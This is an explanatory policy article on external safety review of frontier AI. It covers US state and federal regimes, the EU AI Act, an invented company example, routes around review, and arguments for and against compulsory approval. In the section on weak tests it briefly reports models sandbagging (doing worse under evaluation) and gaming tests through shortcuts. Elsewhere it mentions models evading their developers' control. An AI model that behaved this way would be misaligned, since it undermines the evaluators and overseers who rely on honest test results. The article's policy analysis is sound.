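# Routes by which AI developers avoid external safety review

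## What external safety review is and when it applies

External safety review is the testing of an AI model, or an audit of its developer, by a body the developer does not control. It mostly concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, and the severe harms they might cause. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

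As of early December 2026, most external review happens only if the developer agrees to it. Review is compulsory only when a model or its developer meets a condition set by statute, and a model can fail to meet that condition without anyone intending it.

Review takes three forms, which public debate often confuses. In pre-release testing, outsiders measure what a model can do in dangerous fields and try to break its safeguards before customers or the public can use it. A compliance audit is an outside check that a developer follows the law and its own published safety rules. The auditor may never use the model. Under the Illinois act, for example, the audit report must cover whether the developer "substantially complied", any material deviations, and the state of its internal controls. A company with weak safety rules could pass by following them exactly.

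Government access to a model is the loosest of the three. A state body gets to use the model, which may or may not involve testing it. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, provides for early federal access partly so that officials and developers can pick "trusted partners" and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. That is a sensible use of early access, but it need not produce a judgment on whether the model is safe to release.

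Much of the law in this field requires disclosure, which is not external review. A developer that publishes a system card (its own report on a model's capabilities, risks and safety tests) is still assessing itself. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley notes that California, New York and parts of the EU's AI Act generally have developers assess and disclose their risks, while Illinois adds independent verification.

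### The reviewers and their powers

The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It tests models by agreement with developers and has no power of its own to demand them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with its predecessor in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the June order into effect.

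By November the center seems to have been renamed. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and reports that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. No developer controls CAISI, so its tests count as external review, whether or not it is independent of the White House.

Britain's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is also a government body that tests models developers give it access to. Private evaluators do similar work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures the length and complexity of the tasks a model can finish on its own. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for models that deceive the people overseeing them. Anyone can test a product once it is on sale, but these groups need the developer's cooperation to test a model earlier or with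 its safeguards off.

The exception is the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, when a developer's documents are insufficient or when it is investigating EU-wide risks. It can require access to the model through an API or to its source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Before then, the Commission negotiated access. On 1 June, the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to the company's Mythos model, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

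### Four kinds of trigger

A review trigger is whatever makes a review duty apply. There are four kinds, and most regimes combine two or three.

The usual **event** that triggers review is release, so when review applies depends on how the law defines release. In the Illinois act, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless the main purpose is research, development or evaluation. Without that exception, a developer that sent a model to METR for testing would trigger its own release duties. With it, sending the same model to the same company may or may not count as deployment, depending on the main purpose of the transfer. The EU's equivalent is "placing on the market", the first supply of a model for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free.

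The three US state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a fragment of a word). A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, would therefore need roughly 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. Illinois also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under its threshold by splitting training into stages. The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", and its developer takes on further duties.

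Revenue is the other common measure of size. The heavier state duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Size is easy to check, but it is only a proxy for danger. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

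The June order instead uses tested capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their skill at cyber operations. This test is closer to the actual concern than a count of computing operations is, but outsiders cannot tell where the threshold is.

Which rules apply to a model depends partly on location. New York's law covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). From January 2027, a large developer will need a current disclosure statement on file before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model even partly in Illinois. The EU's rules apply to models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based.

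External review can be set up by agreement, as it is in CAISI's testing, the June framework and the contracts of private evaluators. A newer agreement is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess them, and a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (TechSpot, 2026) found no penalty for breaking it and reported that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

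### The regimes in December 2026

Of the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, only California's is in effect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026). The Illinois act, SB 315, takes effect on the same day, but its audit requirement doesn't apply until 1 January 2028.

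| Regime | Status | Trigger | Reviewer | What the reviewer examines | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Operating | Agreement with each developer | CAISI | The model, often before release | No |
| US voluntary framework (June 2026 order) | Final since August 2026; text unpublished | Agreement, plus an NSA finding on cyber capability; access for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Federal agencies | The model's cyber capability | No |
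| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | Signed 29 September 2026 | Signature | External auditor, apparently of the company's choosing | Internal controls | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Placing on the EU market; further duties above 10²⁵ operations | AI Office | Documents, and the model if the Office demands access | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Signature, for models with systemic risk | Outside evaluators whom the developer appoints; the AI Office reads the reports | The model's systemic risks | Signing is optional |
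| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations; more than $500 million revenue for the heavier duties; deployment for the model report | None; a state office receives summaries | Nothing independently | Disclosure yes, outside review no |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same sizes as California; a model developed, deployed or operating in New York | None; the Department of Financial Services enforces | Nothing independently | Disclosure yes, outside review no |
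| Illinois SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; audit from 1 January 2028 | Same sizes as California | Auditor whom the developer hires | Compliance with the act's safety-framework and reporting duties | Yes, from 2028 |

The federal framework is hard to describe because almost no outsiders have seen it. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that only a select group of companies would know the details, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found it still unpublished on 10 September. The order behind the framework is public. Its text ties the 30-day review period to a model's release to "other trusted partners", which may come months before public release. Press accounts have blurred this term. PPC Land, for instance, describes a review of up to 30 days before public release.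 The order also rules out reading the section as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary document that gives developers a recognized way to show compliance with the AI Act. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but does not require an external evaluator. The Code requires one unless the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one, or can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed. A developer that does not sign the Code must satisfy the AI Office some other way.

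The last column shows that little external review is compulsory. The AI Office can demand access to a model, and Illinois will require an audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having no analog in California or New York law. Neither measure requires outsiders to test every frontier model before its release.

### An invented example

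Larkfield is a made-up American company with revenue of $2 billion in 2026 and staff in California, New York and Illinois. Early in 2027 it finishes training a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, above every compute threshold in the table. It uses the model internally from March, gives it to 50 partner companies in April, and publishes the weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone run and change the model) in July. This example assumes that the laws have not changed since December 2026.

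Larkfield has some duties before March. It is a large frontier developer, so California already requires it to publish a safety framework, and it must have its disclosure statement on file in Illinois. If it plans to sell in Europe, it must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training will exceed 10²⁵ operations.

When Larkfield deploys the model internally in March, no law requires outside testing. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* requires Larkfield to give the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, and Illinois has a matching rule. The summaries are confidential, and in Illinois they are due every three months by default, so the first could reach the state in June, well after the partners receive the model in April. Larkfield can also volunteer for external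 review. If the NSA designates the model as covered, the 30-day federal window falls in the weeks before the April handover.

**The limited release in April** triggers the most duties. If the partners use the model in their own work, Larkfield has deployed it and must publish a report on the model no later than the handover. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) describes this requirement in California's law, under which the report comes before a new frontier model goes to third parties. A large developer's report must include summaries of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it can lawfully state that none did. If the 50 partners are mainly testing the model for flaws, Larkfield has not deployed it and does not have to publish a report yet.

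Whether EU rules apply depends on where the model is offered. If Larkfield has even one commercial partner in the EU, it has probably placed the model on the Union market. It then has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft, and the AI Office can demand access. If Larkfield has signed the Code, it must also give the Office a report on the model and, unless an exception applies, have outsiders evaluate it.

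**July, open-weight release.** This step triggers few new duties. The state definitions of deployment already cover "modification" and "copying", so Larkfield has no new report to publish if the July weights are the April model. A substantially modified version would need one. If all 50 partners were outside the EU, the European duties start in July, because anyone in the Union can then download the model. The AI Act's lighter treatment of open-source models does not extend to those with systemic risk. No regime in the table requires a separate outside test when weights are published, although this is the only one of Larkfield's three steps that it cannot reverse.

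The Illinois audit will take place in January 2028 at the earliest, half a year after the weights were released, and it covers Larkfield's paperwork and controls more than the model.

The penalties also differ widely. California caps them at $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois cap them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company of Larkfield's size, $1 million is 0.05% of annual revenue, while the European maximum of 3% of revenue would be $60 million.

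### Five routes past review

Larkfield broke no law, and no US statute had required an outsider to test its model by the time everyone had a copy. A model can get past external review by five main routes:

- **Internal deployment.** The developer puts a working model to use inside the company and gives it to nobody else, so the release that would start most duties never happens.
- **Open-weight release.** The developer publishes the weights, after which outsiders can test the model freely but nobody can withdraw it on the strength of what they find.
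- **Choice of country and of governments.** The developer launches late, or not at all, where review is compulsory, or gives one government's testers a model that it withholds from another's.
- **Competition.** With a rival about to launch, the developer gives testers less time or an unfinished version, or skips the test.
- **Federal preemption.** Companies and their allies campaign for federal law to displace state law, which could end a duty such as the Illinois audit before it starts.

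These routes work in different ways. Internal deployment and the choice of country keep a model outside the trigger for review, while preemption changes the trigger itself. Governments as well as companies change triggers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments replaced a compute test for large developers with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum first penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Rushed testing meets the trigger in form only, since a review takes place and the developer can mention it in the system card, but the reviewers had little chance of finding anything. Open-weight release usually meets the trigger in full, but people dispute whether a review tied to the moment of release is of much use when the release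 is permanent.

Motive is a separate question and is usually harder to establish. A company may keep a model in-house because it is unfinished or costs too much to serve to customers. It may hold back a launch in Europe because of privacy law, or everywhere because a government asked it to. Larkfield's biggest gap, the lack of an outside test before July, existed because no US legislature had required one.

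## The case for compulsory outside review

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped found modern AI, wants states to license frontier AI as they license medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. He argued in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026 that developers must first show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy. Under that rule, Larkfield could not have given its model to anyone until independent experts were satisfied that it was safe.

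Most supporters of outside review share the reasoning for making it compulsory, though few go that far. A developer knows more about its model than anyone else does. It also gains from an early launch and bears only part of any harm, so its own tests cannot settle whether the launch is safe. Outsiders who test by invitation depend on the developer's goodwill, so they cannot press it hard. Access therefore has to be a legal right, and the findings must be able to change or stop a release.

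### Why the developer's own tests are not enough

Once a product is released, users complain about it, academics test it and journalists write about it. Before then, outsiders learn only what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe the result as circular, because regulators need information that only regulation could force companies to disclose.

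Developers' superior knowledge is a reason to trust them only if their interests match the public's. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers have a structural conflict of interest. The company that wants to release a model also decides whether it is too risky to release, and its safety staff come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. Bengio makes a similar complaint in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), adding that chief executives face pressure from shareholders, the profit motive and the race they believe they are in.

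This could distort a decision. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that another month of testing would cost Larkfield $100 million in delayed sales and cut the chance of a $40 billion accident by half a percentage point. The month is worth 0.005 × $40 billion = $200 million to the world, twice what it costs. But Larkfield cannot lose more than it owns. If the company is worth $10 billion, the month saves it only 0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million, half what the delay costs, so it launches without the extra testing.

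That calculation leaves out reputation, which gives companies a real reason to be careful. It also suggests compulsory insurance as a remedy. If Larkfield had to insure the full $40 billion, its insurer would want the extra month. Bengio would require liability insurance as well as licensing. But insurers also need reliable information about the model, and Brundage and colleagues report that some already exclude AI harms from their policies. Insurance seems more likely to create demand for outside review than to replace it.

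A company could try to solve the problem internally. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) examine a team that reports directly to the board and can see almost everything. Large listed companies already have such teams, and one at an AI company could get deeper access than most outsiders do. It would help where managers hide bad news from their board, but much less where the board itself wants the early launch.

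### Why access by invitation is not enough

Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give evaluators access to their private models voluntarily, and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side." Chan attributed short testing windows and limited access to the same cause.

Chan described pressure but no specific case of a buried finding. Better evidence would be hard to get, since an evaluator that softened a report would have the same reasons to keep quiet about it. The terms of the work do fit Chan's account. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually set them in confidential contracts and can influence when a test happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes.

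Companies can also let access lapse. In 2024 AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracked developers' safety practices, pointed out that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since. Access has grown a good deal since then, but developers still set the terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In November 2026 the company announced its first embedded assessors, from four organizations, but many safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The program is a pilot and may widen, but the assessors have no right to demand more access if it doesn't.

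A second argument for compulsion would hold even if every evaluator were fearless. Review takes money and time, so a voluntary system puts careful developers at a disadvantage and leaves careless ones unexamined. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and now runs an institute that promotes auditing, said of the companies that "there's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts" (interview quoted in The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*).

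### What an independent evaluator would need

More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, including Brundage and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, set out minimum terms in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems. They addressed the letter to companies and did not call for a particular law, but it is the clearest recent account of what independence would involve.

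The signatories want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, including to systems, data and offices, and to speak to staff one on one. One reason to give testers more access than a customer has is that a skilled user may get dangerous help out of a model even if testers with an ordinary account could not. Testers' failure is much better evidence that users will fail too if the testers had the safety filters off and permission to retrain the model, as AI Lab Watch proposed. Brundage and colleagues would add records of computing use, decision logs and interviews. If a company refuses access without good reason, they want auditors to draw an unfavorable conclusion, as financial auditors may.

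The time an evaluator needs depends on how much it takes on trust. Brundage and colleagues sketch four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors work for a few weeks, rely heavily on what the company tells them, and could miss deliberate concealment. At the next level, they spend months gathering direct evidence and check that the model they tested is the one in use. The two highest levels aim to catch undisclosed training runs and outright deception, but the methods for them do not fully exist yet. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000–$600,000 for the lowest level and several million dollars a year for the highest.

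The forum's signatories want evaluators to publish their findings and evidence, after a time-limited process for removing trade secrets, personal data and material that would endanger security. They also want evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding that continues after an unflattering report. Brundage and colleagues would accept less public disclosure. The board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary that the auditor certifies as fair.

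It is harder to settle who should choose the evaluator. The letter rules out evaluators that frontier companies own or govern, and payment that depends on the result, but a company could meet those terms and still pick its own reviewer. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies do this has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Illinois nevertheless leaves the hiring to the developer. California has taken a step toward controlling the pool of evaluators. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and SB 813, on how outside organizations can verify that AI systems comply with state law.

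Supporters disagree most about the power to order corrections. Bengio's license would let someone refuse permission before training begins. Brundage and colleagues give auditors no such power. They would have private auditors investigate while public authorities set and enforce the rules, as in finance. Their formal recommendation is only that governments require audits of the AI they buy. They also discuss a general mandate but leave its form open, noting that it could burden innovators without a matching gain in safety.

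Caution about a veto over releases is reasonable, because the argument from conflict of interest shows only that the public needs facts from someone other than the developer. Guaranteed testing with published results would supply those facts, and customers, insurers and courts could act on them. Justifying a veto also requires the premise that some harms would be too large or too permanent for anyone to correct afterward. People who accept that premise tend to take positions close to Bengio's.

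Legislators have mostly required far less than outside review. A California panel recommended in a draft report that an independent outside party evaluate advanced models, and state senator Scott Wiener praised its recommendations as a "thoughtful balance", according to LAist. Wiener's SB 53, as enacted, left that recommendation out.

### How far the drug and nuclear comparisons hold

The United States made approval before sale compulsory for drugs only after a medicine called sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937. Brundage and colleagues cite the case as part of a pattern in which outside scrutiny arrives only after a disaster. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies must now give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial plans and results before and during testing, when people understand the risks least. AI developers, by contrast, owe regulators most of their information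 only when they release a model.

Drug companies submit their trials to a regulator, which judges the evidence. Applied to AI, the comparison supports requiring developers to disclose their own tests and giving a regulator the power to refuse approval. This is slightly different from outside testing, since it would not necessarily involve outside evaluators such as METR.

The comparison with drug trials also fails in two ways. First, a drug trial can test a fixed compound at a stated dose against a defined illness, but nobody has agreed on the equivalent of a safe dose for a general-purpose model, or even on a unit for measuring one. Existing AI laws contain few substantive safety standards that a reviewer could apply. Second, an approved compound stays the same, while developers keep altering a model and the software around it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can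 therefore become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that a certificate lapse when the model changes materially, but experts have not agreed on how large a change that is.

On-site nuclear inspection fits a changing system better. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants, with real-time access to monitoring data, so its oversight does not depend on a single approval. Joe Bak-Coleman observes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that the embedded evaluators the forum's letter calls for borrow from this arrangement. But unlike nuclear inspectors, who represent a regulator, embedded evaluators are for now present only at the company's invitation.

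A nuclear inspector also has an easier object to inspect. A reactor has physical boundaries, and engineers know which readings signal danger. Kwon and Casper describe models inside companies that call on other models, edit the code those models rely on and start new training runs, which makes it hard to say where the system under inspection ends. An AI inspector could be on site every day and still have no agreed measure of danger. The nuclear comparison is good evidence for continuous access, but it is little help in deciding what should count as a failure.

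### Whether there are enough reviewers

Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Evaluators are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialist nonprofits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessment. METR had between 21 and 50 employees, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and UK AISI, the largest they listed, reported more than 100 technical staff.

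Those numbers are small relative to the pace of releases. Gomez and colleagues, citing 2024 data, put the gap between major releases at roughly 110 days, so an audit that takes several months would barely finish before the next model arrived. A law that requires more audits than competent people can perform will produce quick, poor ones. A shortage of evaluators can also give developers a legal way to avoid review, as under the EU Code, which makes an exception for developers that find no qualified evaluator.

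Supporters reply that demand for auditors will create a supply of them, as it did for the laboratories that test consumer products, and that universities have many people who could train for the work. This is plausible but would be slow, and a phased start like the one in Illinois would help. But the reviews that are easiest to staff reveal the least about the model. In Gomez and colleagues' comparison, audits of a company's governance use established methods and stay valid the longest, while tests of the model itself need scarce specialists and go out of date the fastest. A legislature that wants compulsory review soon will therefore be tempted to settle for governance audits.

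The capacity objection is therefore a strong argument against requiring every release to wait for a full outside audit, but a much weaker one against giving a regulator a right of access that it can use selectively, as the AI Office can.

### Whether paid auditors stay independent

Compulsory review can also fail because the reviewer comes to depend on the company. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Their account of the Boeing 737 MAX is more troubling for the case for compulsory review, because aircraft certification was already compulsory when two crashes killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator had delegated so much of the work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure from management.

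Because there are few frontier AI developers, auditors who specialize in them would depend more on each client for income. In other fields, rules commonly treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. An auditor with six equal clients and no other business would get about 17% of its fees from each.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for independence, misses recent jobs at the company and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access as leverage over a current evaluation. A legal right of access would largely solve this second problem, since a company could no longer deny a critic access. It would not address job offers or who pays for the evaluation.

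Brundage and colleagues list other ways to pay, including insurers, an industry levy and a fund run by a regulator, but found too little evidence to recommend one. A common body could also do the testing. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before deployment. The proposal that prompted the talks was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers. No single developer would control such a body, but the developers might control it jointly.

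A favorable audit could help a company defend itself in court, so an auditor unwilling to challenge the company may leave the public worse off than no auditor would. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

If government takes over the reviews, evaluators will depend on politicians instead of developers. David Duvenaud, who once led an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic, said that evaluators need protection from retaliation and must not be "politically captured" (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*). The reported order to CAISI to pause its public reports illustrates the risk of political interference. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body that would inspect the auditors and could revoke their credentials.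 It would get money from several sources, and more than one government could appoint and remove its board members. No such body exists yet for AI.

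## The case against making release depend on outside approval

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that developers might release new AI models only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Anthropic's Mythos had prompted the idea. The company had kept the model from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Free-market think tanks, industry-aligned advisers and some academics opposed government approval, according to a news article reposted by the advocacy group Encode.

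Many of these critics accept testing but object to a rule that would keep a finished model off the market until an outsider approves it. Some want the government to test more models than it does now, and the policy analyst Dean Ball would consider compulsory audits of the largest developers. The critics give five reasons for opposing the rule, and different people rely on different ones.

### Tests too weak to decide a launch

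An approval rule needs a test that safe models pass and dangerous ones fail. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, doubts that a government could devise one, because a language model, unlike a drug, responds to a nearly endless range of inputs and even its developer cannot predict all its failures. Lyons concludes that a certificate would give at most "a false sense of security". Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, used the same phrase.

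Research on current tests gives this argument considerable support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes multiple-choice tests that models can pass by using shortcuts, which inflates their scores. In experiments, models have also done worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern called sandbagging. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

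An approval rule that relies on a weak test could block more safe models than dangerous ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of the next 200 models are dangerous, and that the test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. The rule would block 8 dangerous models and 19 safe ones, and let 2 dangerous models through.

Nineteen needless delays may be acceptable if the eight accidents prevented would be very large. Without outside review, the developer would still rely on tests that are no better. The deeper access that Brundage and colleagues recommend should make those tests more reliable. A demonstration is also stronger evidence than a score. If a tester gets a model to break into a secure network, the model clearly has that ability, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. Weak tests are therefore a stronger objection to requiring every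 model to earn a certificate than to a power to stop a launch after a clear finding of danger.

### What delay costs

*Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) argues that federal review is too slow for AI, because developers often build new models in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft.

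Even a short wait for approval could be expensive. Dean Ball argues in *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 Hyperdimensional essay, that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day wait uses up about a sixth of it. Ball discloses in the essay that he was about to join OpenAI. He would build a team there to shape the company's frontier AI policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

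If every competitor waits the same 30 days, each loses much less, because their models still come out in the same order. The commercial argument therefore depends heavily on rivals that the rule cannot cover. Castro expects other countries to keep producing frontier models and notes that anyone can download open-weight models released abroad. American companies would bear the burden of review, while determined attackers would find similar capabilities elsewhere.

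Delaying a release also keeps the model from people who could use it to protect themselves. Castro points out that critical systems already run on insecure code, and a model that finds the flaws can help repair them. Lyons adds that large companies can absorb the cost of compliance much more easily than start-ups, so a licensing rule meant to restrain large companies may protect them from competition.

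However, defenders do not have to wait for a public launch. Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so that they could strengthen their security first. Early access meets much of the objection, though small businesses and local governments are unlikely to be included. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that scrutiny makes commercial sense because independent evaluation builds the trust that wide adoption depends on. It cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI. This is evidence of low trust, but it does not show that outside review would raise it.

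### Faults that appear only in use

Ball writes that "you cannot purely think your way to safety." Anthropic released a later model, Fable, with very strict safeguards, and Ball thinks the company could have learned to loosen them safely only by watching how large numbers of people used it.

Public use can reveal rare faults that testing before release is likely to miss. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, a team that runs 10,000 random trials has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A service that handles 10 million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily. Some faults also depend on how people use a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical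 advice, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks many of the most serious risks come from companies' internal use of their models. She worries that barriers to release would do nothing about those risks and would lengthen the period in which the public and independent experts have no access. She would rather involve regulators as advisers before release than give them a veto.

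Finding a model's faults through public use works best when the faults are common, cause limited harm and can be repaired. It works badly when a fault's first appearance is a catastrophe, or when the model's weights are already public. Comparing the amount of testing with the amount of public use also undervalues testers, because they deliberately look for the worst behavior they can find. And a criminal who discovers a dangerous ability has no reason to report it. The faults that public use reveals are a strong reason to keep monitoring a model after launch, but public use cannot replace a search for the gravest dangers beforehand.

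### A power to punish and to censor

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to allow his department unrestricted use of its models, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?* The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Castro asks readers to imagine the same dispute if the government could also have held up every commercial release of Anthropic's frontier models.

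An official who can block a release could pressure a company without openly refusing approval, because delay alone would cost the company money and it could end the delay by making concessions. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, cites China as a warning. In 2022 China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for public generative AI services. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied that a model fitted "core socialist values". Loesel fears that officials in Washington could similarly move from asking about safeguards against cyberweapons to asking why a model disagrees with federal policy.

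American law especially disfavors prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before expression. Whether this principle protects AI models is unsettled. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that it covers their outputs, because Americans have a right to receive information from any source and because a developer's choices about training data and safeguards resemble an editor's. Salib (2024) argues that the outputs are not protected speech, because a system built to say almost anything expresses neither its maker's thoughts nor its user's, although a weaker form of protection still applies. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system either way. US courts already expect licensing systems for speech to have clear standards, quick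 decisions and access to a judge.

Fear of political abuse extends beyond opponents of regulation. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who worries a great deal about AI risk, objected to opaque, case-by-case decisions. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, written by a critic of the industry, warns that officials who control access to a valuable technology can reward allies and punish enemies. It adds that leading companies may welcome the arrangement because being named "trusted partners" by the government helps keep competitors out. Three years earlier, Howard (2023) had made the broader argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that strict licensing would concentrate power.

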